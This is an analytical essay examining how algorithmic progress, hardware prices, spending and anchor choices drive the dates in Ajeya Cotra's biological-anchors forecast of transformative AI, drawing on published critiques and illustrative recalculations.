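Threefold progress a year halves the compute requirement every 7.6 months, about three times as fast as Cotra assumed. This rate is in line with recent estimates for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them, which correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The faster rate brings the crossing forward by less than a year, because the requirement falls to its floor of 3e31 FLOP in 2031 and affordable compute takes another 12 years to reach that level. Even if researchers made all three orders of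 magnitude of progress on the first day of 2025, the crossing would still come in 2043.

Without the cap, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude by 2036. The developer could then afford the training run several years before spending reached its ceiling, at less than a tenth of the cost.

For this anchor, if the halving time is shorter than about 22 months, algorithmic progress reaches its cap before the crossing, and the date stays the same. Cotra's setting is almost exactly at this threshold. Ho and colleagues report a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months around their estimate for language models, and almost any value in that interval would leave the medium-horizon date at 2043. A halving time longer than two years delays the crossing. At 3.5 years, for example, the date is 2050.

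The cap has the opposite pattern when the halving time is two years. Lowering it matters a good deal, but raising it doesn't matter at all, because progress has not quite reached three orders by 2044. With threefold progress a year, every change in the cap counts until it reaches about five orders:

| Cap (orders of magnitude) | Halving every 2 years | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2066 | 2066 |
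| 1 | 2058 | 2058 |
| 2 | 2051 | 2051 |
| 3 | 2044 | 2043 |
| 4 | 2044 | 2039 |
| 5 | 2044 | 2036 |

Changing only one of the two algorithmic settings can therefore make algorithms seem less important than they are. Speeding up progress while keeping the cap, or raising the cap while keeping the halving time, would make the forecast look insensitive to algorithms. Making both changes brings the crossing forward by eight years.

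### How much each trend contributes

In the central case, algorithms close 2.9 of the 7.9 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2044, spending closes 2.7 and hardware closes 2.3, so the three contribute about equally by this measure.

With no algorithmic progress, the crossing moves from 2044 to 2066. If spending stays at $1 billion, the crossing also moves to about 2066, since hardware prices keep falling and make up the difference. If hardware prices never fall below their 2025 level, there is no crossing this century, because the training run would cost about $75 trillion even after algorithms had reached their cap, and the spending ceiling in 2100 is $2.4 trillion. Hardware contributes least by 2044, but it is the hardest of the three trends to replace because it has the most room left to improve.

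The medium-horizon crossing year depends less on how quickly spending grows than on how high its ceiling is. Spending reaches the ceiling before the crossing, so a government that raised spending to 1% of GDP in 2028 would pay for larger runs sooner, but none large enough to bring the date forward. Using Hadshar's doubling time of 2.5 years moves the crossing only to 2045, while a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP would move it to 2051.

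Anchor size affects the crossing year through the same arithmetic. Lowering the medium-horizon requirement from 3e34 to 3e33 FLOP would move the crossing three years earlier, to 2041, while raising it to 3e35 would move it seven years later, to 2051. The delay is longer because the extra compute has to accumulate after spending has reached its ceiling and the algorithms have reached their cap. Since the anchor's distribution spans several orders of magnitude, it produces a long tail of late dates even if the possible requirements are spread evenly around the median.

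A slower halving time can also cancel out the advantage of a smaller anchor. The genome anchor starts an order of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor, but its requirement halves every three years instead of every two, so both cross in 2044. The lifetime anchor has the slowest algorithmic progress but crosses first, around 2029, because its gap in 2025 is only 1.4 orders of magnitude.

These rates may also explain why four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though the estimates of the training requirement span 17 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's review found this suspicious. Three exponential trends acting together close about eight orders of magnitude in the 20 years after 2025, so requirements that differ by a factor of a million can easily be met within 15 years of each other. The closeness of the dates is therefore weak evidence either that independent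 methods agree on the truth or that someone adjusted the model to give a reasonable answer.

### How far to trust the simplified dates

Cotra's model, which combines whole distributions and lets the trends level off gradually, did not produce any of these years. If the requirement and the spending both approach their limits smoothly, the central medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to about 2046. Starting algorithmic progress in 2020 instead of 2025 makes the date earlier, moving it from 2044 to 2043, or from 2050 to 2048 with a halving time of 3.5 years.

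The published median of 2052 is later than the medium-horizon crossing mainly because 35% of the weight lies on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that no anchor is large enough. Most of the probability needed to reach 50% overall must therefore come from the other anchors, which happens only once available compute covers well over half of the probability in their distributions.

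## What the conservative and aggressive settings change

Cotra's conservative settings move the median much further from her best guess of 2050 than her aggressive ones do. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes the fourth part of her report, where she puts her "most aggressive plausible median" at about 2040, ten years before her best guess, and her most conservative one at about 2090, 40 years after it.

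| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | about 2090 | 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Algorithmic halving time | unconfirmed | 2 to 3.5 years | unconfirmed |
| Cap on algorithmic progress | unconfirmed | 2 to 5 orders | unconfirmed |
| Hardware price halving time | unconfirmed | 2.5 years | unconfirmed |
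| Largest training run in 2025 | $300 million | $1 billion | unconfirmed |
| Later growth and ceiling of spending | unconfirmed | doubling every 2 years, up to 1% of GDP | unconfirmed |

The only confirmed input in the conservative and aggressive columns is the $300 million training run, which Hadshar gives as Cotra's conservative forecast. Whether Cotra changed the anchor weights or the 2020 training requirements between the settings is also unconfirmed.

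The smaller training run explains very little of the 40-year delay. Spending starts about half an order of magnitude lower, so at the best-guess growth rate it reaches its ceiling three and a half years later, in 2046. After that the two paths are identical. The medium-horizon crossing moves only from early 2044 to the end of the year.

### What the published figures imply

Cotra offers these figures as the limits of what someone could reasonably believe, so they may not be direct outputs of the model. She writes that a range of 2% to 45% by 2036 "could potentially be defensible", and says she could see herself reaching views of 60% to 90% by 2100. The figures still constrain the settings somewhat.

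Cotra holds 10% of the weight in reserve, which keeps the forecast below 90%. An aggressive figure of 90% by 2100 therefore requires even the evolution anchor to be almost entirely within reach, unless she reduced the reserve or allowed for routes to transformative AI that the model leaves out.

The conservative figure of 60% probably includes some of the long-horizon anchor's probability, unless the conservative setting also changes the anchors' weights. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's conservative assumptions do not bring the evolution anchor close to affordable by 2100. The lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors have a combined weight of 65%, so they could account for all 60 points only if 92% of their probability fell within the affordable range by then.

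The conservative probability rises from 50% in about 2090 to 60% in 2100, or about one percentage point a year, while the best-guess forecast gains only 0.6 points a year after 2050. The difference could be due to rounding or to slower trends, which take longer to reach their plateaus. For example, if hardware prices halved every 3.5 years from 2025, they would reach Cotra's limit around 2088 instead of 2070.

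### An illustrative pair of settings

Separating the inputs requires a full set of numbers, so the calculations below use invented slow and fast settings. They are not Cotra's.

| Input | Slow | Best guess | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 3 to 5.3 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 2.3 years |
| Cap | 1 to 4 orders | 2 to 5 orders | 3 to 6 orders |
| Hardware price halving time | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
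| Spending, at every date | a third of best guess | $1 billion in 2025, later 1% of GDP | three times best guess |
| 2020 requirement, every anchor | ten times best guess | Cotra's medians | a tenth of best guess |

Some evidence supports a few of these values. The slow hardware trend is the 2008 to 2018 trend, and the fast halving time for the medium-horizon anchor is the unadjusted trend in image classification. Slow spending starts close to her conservative $300 million. The rest are round numbers, chosen to vary each input by a plausible amount in both directions.

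The median forecast depends on whole distributions, so the calculation also needs a shape for each anchor. Assume that the logarithm of each requirement follows a bell curve centred on the anchor's median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The probability that the computation is affordable in year t is then

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Φ([log A(t) − log Rᵢ(t)] ÷ 3)

Here wᵢ is an anchor's weight, A(t) is affordable compute, and Rᵢ(t) is the anchor's median requirement after algorithmic progress. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the median into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. All trends start in 2025 and stop abruptly at their limits.

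With the best-guess inputs, this gives a probability of 8% by 2030, 19% by 2036, 52% by 2050 and 76% by 2100. Cotra's figures are 8%, 18%, 47% and 78%. The median is 2049, three years earlier than hers, which is close enough for comparing inputs.

The slow settings give a median of 2080, 31 years later than the central settings, and the fast settings give 2039, ten years earlier. The range is lopsided, like Cotra's, and fairly modest changes to the settings produced it. Using a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude instead of three would move none of the three medians by more than two years.

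The results match Cotra's less closely for early dates. The slow settings give 8% by 2036, four times her conservative figure, partly because bell curves put more probability on very small requirements than her trimmed distributions do. Many other combinations of inputs would also produce medians near 2040 and 2090, so the similar medians aren't evidence of which inputs she used.

### Changing one input at a time

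The table below gives the median year after changing a single input. The two algorithmic settings change together.

| Input changed | From best guess to slow | From best guess to fast | All slow, this one fast | All fast, this one slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 2049 | 2049 | 2080 | 2039 |
| Algorithms | 2055 | 2043 | 2060 | 2043 |
| Hardware prices | 2055 | 2045 | 2058 | 2041 |
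| Spending | 2052 | 2046 | 2070 | 2041 |
| 2020 requirement | 2055 | 2044 | 2060 | 2043 |

With the other inputs held at their best guesses, changing the algorithmic progress assumption moves the median forecast by five or six years in either direction, about as much as a tenfold error in the training requirement. No single input delays the median to anywhere near 2080, the result when all four inputs take their conservative settings. Together those settings delay the median by 31 years, although their separate delays add up to only 21. The aggressive settings bring the median forward by about 17 years if their separate effects are added up, but by only ten when they are combined.

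The two algorithmic settings also interact with each other:

- Slower halving times alone move the median to 2052, lower caps alone move it to late 2054, and both together move it only a few months further.
- Faster halving times or higher caps alone bring the median forward by less than two years, while both together bring it forward by almost six.

On the slow side, a low cap allows so little total progress that its speed hardly matters. On the fast side, as with the medium-horizon crossing year, changing only one of the two settings misses most of their combined effect.

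### Why the shares depend on the order

The slow and fast medians are 41 years apart. Changing only the algorithmic inputs from slow to fast, with everything else slow, brings the median forward by 20 years, or about half of that gap. Changing the same inputs from fast to slow, with everything else fast, delays the median by four years, or a tenth of the gap.

Each order of magnitude takes longer to gain once some trends have levelled off. Under the slow settings, falling hardware prices provide most of the remaining growth around 2080, and gaining an order of magnitude takes about ten years. Under the fast settings, the medium-horizon anchor gains one in about two years around 2039, when spending, hardware and algorithms are all improving quickly.

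In a move from the slow settings to the fast ones, an input accounts for the most years when it is changed first. If an analyst changes algorithms first, they account for the 20 years from 2080 to 2060, and the other three inputs share the remaining 21. If the analyst changes algorithms last, they account for only the four years from 2043 to 2039. Adding up the effects of changing each input alone doesn't solve the problem either. Those effects total about 72 years when measured from the slow settings and about 12 when measured from the fast settings, while the full range is 41 years.

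Hardware prices level off at the same limit, in 2088 if progress is slow and in 2061 if it is fast, so the difference between the two price paths grows and then disappears. In a forecast for 2095, the speed of hardware progress would no longer matter, but a difference in algorithmic caps would still have its full effect.

There is one way to divide the difference that does not depend on the order. In a fixed year, and for a single anchor, the effects in orders of magnitude simply add up. For the medium-horizon anchor, the gap between the slow and fast settings divides as follows:

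| Source of the gap (orders of magnitude) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hardware prices | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Spending | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2020 requirement | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share due to algorithms | 16% | 30% | 40% |

This method gives a definite answer for each year, but the answer depends on the year, the anchor, and how far apart the slow and fast values are. Widening the range for the caps by one order of magnitude in each direction would raise the share for 2100 from 40% to 57%. Averaging the effect of algorithms over every possible order of changing the inputs would also give a single percentage, but it would depend on the same choices. No single figure can measure how much of Cotra's own range comes from algorithms, and even the order-dependent shares can't be calculated without her full inputs.

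### Which anchors decide the median

If the long-horizon and evolution anchors stayed completely out of reach, a forecast could still pass 50%, but only if about 77% of the other four anchors' combined probability were within reach. This is because those two anchors and the 10% reserve make up 35% of Cotra's weight. With the weights that Epoch AI lists, they make up 40%, and the required share rises to 83%.

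In the illustrative model the long-horizon anchor helps a little, because the lower end of its distribution becomes affordable well before its median. The other four then need to be only 70% to 72% satisfied. At the median year of each setting, the share of each anchor within reach is:

| Anchor | Weight | Slow (2080) | Best guess (2049) | Fast (2039) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
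| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| Genome | 10% | 69% | 64% | 61% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| Evolution | 10% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The columns are very similar, although the dates are 41 years apart. The median arrives when the lifetime and short-horizon anchors are mostly satisfied and the medium-horizon anchor is a little over half satisfied. The settings mainly change how long it takes to reach that point.

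The medium-horizon anchor has the most influence on the median date in every case, because it has the largest weight and its distribution is near its steepest point when the total probability reaches 50%. Under the fast settings, the total is then rising by 4.1 percentage points a year, and this anchor contributes about half of the rise. Nearly all of the lifetime anchor's probability and most of the short-horizon anchor's have already been counted by then.

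Under the best guess, the total rises by only 1.5 points a year at the median. The medium-horizon anchor contributes about a third of that rise and the long-horizon anchor more than a quarter. The long-horizon anchor contributes that much because its algorithmic cap is higher, so software is still reducing its requirement in 2049, when the medium-horizon requirement has already reached its floor. Under the slow settings, the total rises by 0.9 points a year.

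These rates help to explain why the conservative side of the range is so long. A loss of a few percentage points costs little time while the total is climbing quickly, and much more when it is nearly flat:

- Moving five points of weight from the short- to the long-horizon anchor, as in Epoch AI's version, delays the median by about one year under the fast settings, two under the best guess and three under the slow settings.
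- Keeping the 10% reserve, instead of sharing its weight among the six anchors, costs about one, three and six years respectively.

The evolution anchor has little direct influence on the median. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* argued that how fast the anchor's requirement falls hardly matters except in scenarios with very long timelines, because nobody will come close to meeting it. The illustrative model supports this for the median, which moves back by a few months under the best guess and about a year under the slow settings when all algorithmic progress is removed from the evolution anchor. The argument does not hold for the probability by 2100, to which the anchor contributes about four points under the best guess and seven under the fast settings.

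### A range of settings is not a probability interval

Both dates in "2040 to 2090" are medians, so the range shouldn't be read as the period in which transformative AI will probably arrive. Even someone who accepted the aggressive settings would see a 50% chance that the computation would still be unaffordable in 2040. A commenter on *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* similarly argued that Cotra's two outer estimates are not a formal confidence interval and that nobody should average them as if they were.

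The probability interval comes from a single setting and reflects uncertainty about the training requirement, with every other input held fixed. Marius Hobbhahn, who adapted the model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, lists the best-guess forecast's 10th percentile as about 2032 and its 75th as about 2085. That range happens to resemble the range of medians across settings.

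Hobbhahn argues that the forecast is too confident because its halving times for hardware prices and algorithms are "static point estimates", and would prefer distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection. As an example of a judgement that a fuller model would include, it gives a probability of about 80% that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic.

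In a reply to that comment, another reader pointed out that including this uncertainty would also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because a wider distribution has thicker tails on both sides.

The objection is correct, but the effect on the overall forecast may be small. Suppose that the slow and fast settings are equally likely and nothing in between is possible. Averaging their two forecasts gives the following:

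| Probability by | Best guess only | Half slow, half fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| 2036 | 19% | 23% |
| 2050 | 52% | 50% |
| 2100 | 76% | 72% |

Both tails get thicker, by two to four points. The test is demanding because it assumes that all the inputs err in the same direction, while independent errors would partly cancel. The forecast changes so little because the requirement was already uncertain by about 22 orders of magnitude, and the slow and fast settings differ by less than seven in 2050, even for the medium-horizon anchor. Wider input ranges would have a larger effect, and they are easy to defend because the evidence for the caps is weak.

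Fixed inputs are a much bigger problem for anyone who is confident in one anchor. Someone who accepted the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP as exact would get a single crossing year, 2044, from the best-guess settings. The slow settings, which include a tenfold larger requirement, move the crossing to 2075, and the fast settings move it to 2037. With the requirement held at 3e34 FLOP, the slow trends alone would delay the crossing to 2065.

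## Whether the largest anchors become reachable mainly through software

The long-horizon and evolution anchors together carry a quarter of the weight in Cotra's forecast, and with 2020 methods no project could afford either median requirement this century. Affordable compute reaches only about 2.4e35 FLOP in 2100, after spending and hardware prices have levelled off. The long-horizon median of 1e38 FLOP is about 400 times that, and the evolution median of 1e41 is about 400,000 times. Cotra assumes algorithmic progress can cut the two requirements by four and five orders of magnitude, to 1e34 and 1e36 FLOP. Reaching either median this century would therefore require better software, but that doesn't show that software would contribute more than hardware and spending.

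In 2100, affordable compute would be 24 times what the long-horizon anchor requires. The evolution anchor would still be out of reach, because even 1e36 FLOP is four times more than anyone could afford. If hardware prices stayed flat and spending grew 3% a year, closing that gap would take until about 2148.

The evolution anchor is closer to affordable than this date suggests. A dollar buys 1e23 FLOP from 2070 onward, so the evolution run would cost $10 trillion. Cotra's spending ceiling in 2100 is $2.4 trillion, or 1% of GDP. The run would therefore take a little over 4% of one year's GDP, somewhat more than the combined GDP share of Apollo's four peak years. A sufficiently motivated government could cover the shortfall, but spending could not replace software progress altogether. Without algorithmic progress, even the long-horizon run would cost $1 quadrillion, about four times the GDP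 of the largest economy in 2100.

### Adding up the contributions to 2100

The table shows how many orders of magnitude each trend adds by 2100 in the simplified calculation. The 2020 column starts from AlphaStar's cost of about $1 million.

| Orders of magnitude | From 2025 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Spending | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Algorithms, long-horizon anchor | 4.0 | 4.0 |
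| Algorithms, evolution anchor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Needed for the long-horizon anchor | 11.4 | 15.0 |
| Needed for the evolution anchor | 14.4 | 18.0 |

If "mainly" means the largest share, the largest anchors do not become reachable mainly through software. Counting from 2025, hardware contributes the most for both anchors, although its lead over software is small for the evolution anchor. Counting from 2020, spending contributes the most, because Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to rise a thousandfold in five years. Software's share is 31% to 36% counting from 2025 and 24% to 29% counting from 2020.

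Software can be decisive even with a minority share. The long-horizon anchor has only 1.4 orders of magnitude to spare in 2100, and software, cheaper hardware and larger budgets each supply more than that, so without any one of them the anchor would be out of reach that year. The next table holds one input at a time at its 2025 level, using the same illustrative bell curves as before.

| Frozen from 2025 | Long-horizon anchor within reach by 2100 | Evolution anchor within reach by 2100 | Whole forecast for 2100 |
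|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 42% | 76% |
| Spending | 25% | 9% | 50% |
| Algorithms | 19% | 3% | 53% |
| Hardware prices | 9% | 2% | 32% |

Freezing hardware prices has the largest effect in every column. Software matters more than spending for the two largest anchors, but slightly less for the forecast as a whole, because Cotra allows only two or three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress for the anchors that receive most of the weight.

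In calendar time, cheaper hardware provides nearly all of the last step to the long-horizon anchor. Algorithmic progress on that anchor reaches its cap in 2051, and affordable compute takes another 11 years to cover the remaining 1.4 orders of magnitude. Adding up the total contributions of hardware, spending and algorithms doesn't show whether software comes last, because either hardware or algorithms will close the gap if we add it after the other two.

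Software is the only one of the three trends that Cotra sets separately for each anchor, on the grounds that a larger requirement leaves more waste to remove. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets help every anchor equally. If the long-horizon anchor had the short-horizon anchor's cap of two orders of magnitude, its requirement would stop falling at 1e36 FLOP and would stay out of reach this century. It therefore becomes reachable only with two more orders of magnitude of software progress, which would have to come largely from training with shorter horizons.

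These calculations treat the three trends as independent, but they may not be. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe an argument by Carl Shulman and others that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after that computation becomes available. If so, some of the progress credited to software is due to hardware and spending, and a stall in hardware would slow algorithmic progress too. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* likewise suggests that anyone cautious about hardware should be cautious about whatever depends on it, possibly including algorithms. If algorithms do depend on hardware, the "hardware prices" row in the table would be too optimistic.

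### How the cap decides the date

In 2025 the long-horizon requirement is 11.4 orders of magnitude above affordable compute. Hardware, algorithms and rising spending together narrow the gap by 7.4 orders by mid-2042, when spending reaches its ceiling. Hardware, algorithms and economic growth then close another 2.6 orders by late 2051, when algorithmic progress reaches its cap of four orders. Hardware and economic growth close the remaining 1.4 orders at 0.13 a year, so the requirement becomes affordable in 2062, at a cost of about $790 billion.

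The table repeats the calculation with other caps, keeping the halving time at two years.

| Cap (orders of magnitude) | Long-horizon crossing | Evolution crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not this century | not this century |
| 3 | 2070 | not this century |
| 4 | 2062 | not this century |
| 5 | 2057 | not this century |
| 6 | 2057 | 2070 |
| 7 | 2057 | 2067 |

These dates are simplified, and the two 2070 entries are sensitive to how hardware prices approach their limit. Both crossings happen just as prices reach it, and they move to about 2076 if prices level off gradually instead of stopping abruptly.

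Lowering Cotra's cap for the long-horizon anchor by two steps would make that anchor unreachable, and raising her cap for the evolution anchor by one step would make that one reachable. I doubt anyone could defend a cap to within one order of magnitude on the evidence available in 2020, so the claim that only the long-horizon anchor is affordable this century is weak.

The speed of algorithmic progress matters much less. A halving time shorter than two years would not change the long-horizon date, because progress already reaches its cap a decade before the crossing. Lengthening the halving time to 3.5 years would delay the crossing by about four years, to 2066.

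An order of magnitude in the size of the anchor matters as much as an order of magnitude in the cap on software progress. With Epoch AI's lower long-horizon median of about 1e37 FLOP, the crossing comes in 2055, and a cap of only two orders of magnitude would still allow a crossing in 2070. Reaching this lower anchor still requires some software progress, but much less.

Slower hardware progress and limited spending can also offset the gains from faster algorithms. When Astral Codex Ten reran the model with a faster algorithmic halving time but slower hardware progress, slower economic growth and a spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP, the long-horizon anchor had a 40% chance of being affordable by 2100, and the evolution anchor probably remained unaffordable.

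### The case that hardware carries the forecast

A well-known criticism by the blogger nostalgebraist focuses on hardware instead. He argued that Cotra's model, though elaborate, rests on one assumption, that Moore's Law (the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips) continues. If hardware keeps improving for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford even an extremely wasteful method.

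His evidence was the probability of transformative AI by 2100 under different hardware paths. The probability is 78% on Cotra's path, 52% if hardware gains only a factor of six beyond the 144-fold improvement she could foresee in detail, and 34% if computers never improve. The illustrative model gives similar figures of 76%, 53% and 32%, the last with prices frozen in 2025.

The 34% excludes the 144-fold improvement, so the step from 34% to 52% covers almost three orders of magnitude, a rise of about six percentage points for each. Some readers thought the 34% included that improvement, which made the forecast look extremely sensitive to a factor of six.

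Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes nostalgebraist's aside that the lowest figure comes from "just algorithmic progress and no Moore's Law", though that figure also includes growing budgets. By this measure, 44 of the 78 points depend on better hardware. Freezing algorithms in the illustrative model removes 23 points, about half as much.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* likewise argues that the model reaches the extreme amounts of computation required by the largest anchors by 2100 mainly because Cotra assumes that the price of computation will keep falling quickly, and faster than in the decade before she wrote.

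Astral Codex Ten replies that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. It also argues that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, in which case the breakdown would hardly matter.

This is a good answer for the smaller anchors, which under almost any assumption cross while hardware is still improving, but it is less convincing for the largest ones. If hardware prices levelled off after falling five orders of magnitude instead of six, the long-horizon crossing would move from 2062 to 2070. If they levelled off after four, there would be no crossing this century. Losing an order of magnitude of hardware improvement has the same effect here as lowering the algorithmic cap by an order of magnitude.

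Hardware also may not be able to improve for so long. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* who works in the chip industry pointed to a second trend, sometimes called Rock's Law, in which the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. One such factory cost $17 billion in 2020. At these rates, a single factory would cost about a tenth of the world's annual output by 2062, the long-horizon crossing year, and all of it by around 2080.

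Another reader answered that factories have become more productive as they have become more expensive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The commenter replied that nobody can build a fiftieth of a factory and get a fiftieth of the output. Neither trend can continue unchanged to 2080, and it is unclear how much cheaper computation will have become by the time one of them stops holding.

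### Evolution as an upper bound

The evolution anchor adds only about four percentage points to the forecast for 2100. It has had more influence as an argument that transformative AI is likely this century even if one is pessimistic about current methods. Karnofsky writes that by 2060 somebody should be able to afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. By 2100, it should be affordable to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. Largely on this basis, he puts the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and finds it hard to see how anyone could go below 25% for 2060 or one in three for 2100.

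The claim about 2060 roughly matches the simplified calculation, in which affordable compute that year is 5e33 FLOP, half of what the long-horizon median then requires. The claim about 2100 holds only if better algorithms have made each operation about 100,000 times more useful, because the most compute anyone in Cotra's model can afford this century is 2.4e35 FLOP, far short of the 1e41 used in the comparison with evolution. Even with those better algorithms, the illustrative model gives the evolution anchor a 42% chance of being affordable by 2100, a little below the 50% that defenders of the bound have quoted.

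This weakens one attraction of the bound, which is that repeating evolution seems to need only a blind search and enough computers, with no understanding of intelligence. A blind search is too expensive for anyone to run. To make it affordable, researchers would have to learn to run the search five orders of magnitude more efficiently, which takes a good deal of understanding.

Karnofsky makes a broader version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to repeat evolution. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, addressed to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he calls the estimates a "soft upper bound" and quotes Cotra's reasoning that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well get there by that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model's probabilities to be too low for dates such as 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found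 an entirely different path.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the bound assumes the method would work at all. He argued that nobody knows whether a given amount of computation would produce human-level intelligence, and he suspected that scaled-up versions of the language models of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He was wrong about the language models, but his objection still applies to the largest anchors, since nobody has tested any method at 1e34 FLOP, let alone 1e41.

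The broader argument seems stronger to me than the literal one, because 80 years is a long time for a large, well-funded field to find a method that needs less computation. It also relies more on software, because the computation in the evolution anchor only roughly marks when success would be unsurprising, and the success itself would come from methods that nobody has invented yet.

### A search that nobody can specify

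Jennifer Lin, in a prize-winning review of Cotra's work, questioned whether more computation would make an evolutionary search possible. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, she argued that rerunning evolution would take at least three things besides simulated neurons: a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies that connect the brains to the environment. Lin expected the environment to be technically feasible, if expensive, but was more worried about the space of designs.

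Evolution searched over brains whose networks combine forward and feedback connections, change their structure during an animal's life, and update their state by more complicated rules than artificial neural networks do. Lin thinks this space is far bigger than the one 2020 algorithms cover, and that nobody can yet say exactly what it contains. If researchers define the space too narrowly, it may contain nothing intelligent, and the search will then fail however long it runs, but if they define it too broadly, the search may take far more than 1e41 FLOP. She suggests calculating an upper bound by measuring the space and estimating the compute needed to search all of it, but no one has yet measured the space.

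This is a problem for the cap as well as for the anchor. Cotra's cap of five orders of magnitude describes how much the compute needed for the search could fall, which assumes the search would work with the original amount. If it would not, there is no compute requirement for efficiency gains to reduce.

Cotra already accounts for part of this worry by reserving 10% probability for requirements beyond every anchor. One reader described the disagreement as a difference in intuitions about whether the brain has some essential feature outside the searchable space, placing Lin near 50%, Cotra near 10%, and themselves at 5% or less. If the reserve rose to 50% and the other weights shrank in proportion, the illustrative forecast for 2100 would fall from 76% to 42%, and no change in the algorithmic settings could raise it above 50%.

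The record since 2020 supports a smaller reserve. Astral Codex Ten notes that scaling laws, the regular relationships between computation and performance, have mostly held and that progress has not needed a new paradigm. This makes it more likely that methods descended from those of 2020 can reach transformative AI. The record is little evidence that an evolutionary search would work, because no laboratory has relied on one.

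### What revised estimates do to reachability

Several people have recalculated the evolution anchor. To judge whether each revised figure is reachable, we can compare the algorithmic progress it would require by 2100 with Cotra's cap of five orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt collected most of the figures below.

| Basis of the estimate | 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Algorithmic reduction needed (orders) |
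|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching Earth, used as efficiently as by a human body | 2e40 | 4.9 |
| Energy reaching Earth, used as efficiently as by a human brain | 6e40 | 5.4 |
| Cotra's count of neural activity | 1e41 | 5.6 |
| Energy reaching Earth, with rough discounts from the physical limit of computation | 1e45 | 9.6 |
| Cotra's count, adjusted for the chance that evolution on Earth was lucky | up to 1e47 | up to 11.6 |
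| Simulation of every relevant atom | 1e60 | 24.6 |

Only the lowest estimate crosses within Cotra's cap, in 2094. Ahuja and Schmidt offer it as an upper bound because, they argue, most processes on Earth turn energy into computation less efficiently than a human body does. If they are right, the true requirement could be lower and the crossing earlier. But the estimate covers only the computation that evolution performed. Simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself, so rerunning evolution artificially might require more than the estimate.

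At the higher estimates, the anchor is far out of reach. For an estimate of 1e47 FLOP, the necessary reduction in compute would use up nearly all of the roughly 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought considers physically possible for software. A literal simulation of every atom would need a reduction of twice as many orders of magnitude.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thought that Cotra had left out the computation needed to run simulated environments, and gave examples ranging from the video game Minecraft to atmospheric models. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running them for a billion years would add between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 1e41 FLOP.

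Simulating a more detailed world would take far more compute. One participant in the debate proposed dividing the Earth's surface into ten-metre squares and giving each the power of a good graphics card, which totals about 4e24 FLOP per simulated second. Over the 1e16 seconds of evolution, this comes to 4e40 FLOP, less than half of the original anchor and well within its margin of error.

However, better learning algorithms do not necessarily reduce the compute needed to simulate physics. If simulating the environment still took 4e40 FLOP while the rest of the requirement fell to 1e36, the environment would account for almost all of the total. It would exceed affordable compute in 2100 by a factor of about 170,000, however high Cotra had set the cap on algorithmic progress.

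## What happened when others changed the inputs

Cotra published her spreadsheet along with the forecast, and several people entered their own numbers. Their median dates range from about 2030 to after 2100. Nearly all assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, yet some arrived at much later dates because they also changed other inputs.

### Faster algorithms, later dates

In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, shortened the algorithmic halving time to 1.5 years for every anchor, close to the measured trend in image classification. His other changes were mostly pessimistic. He assumed that hardware prices would halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, that the economy would grow by 2% a year instead of 3%, and that spending on a training run would reach at most 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%. He also gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each, which quadrupled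 the lifetime anchor's weight and doubled the evolution anchor's. He mentions no change to the caps or to the distributions within each anchor.

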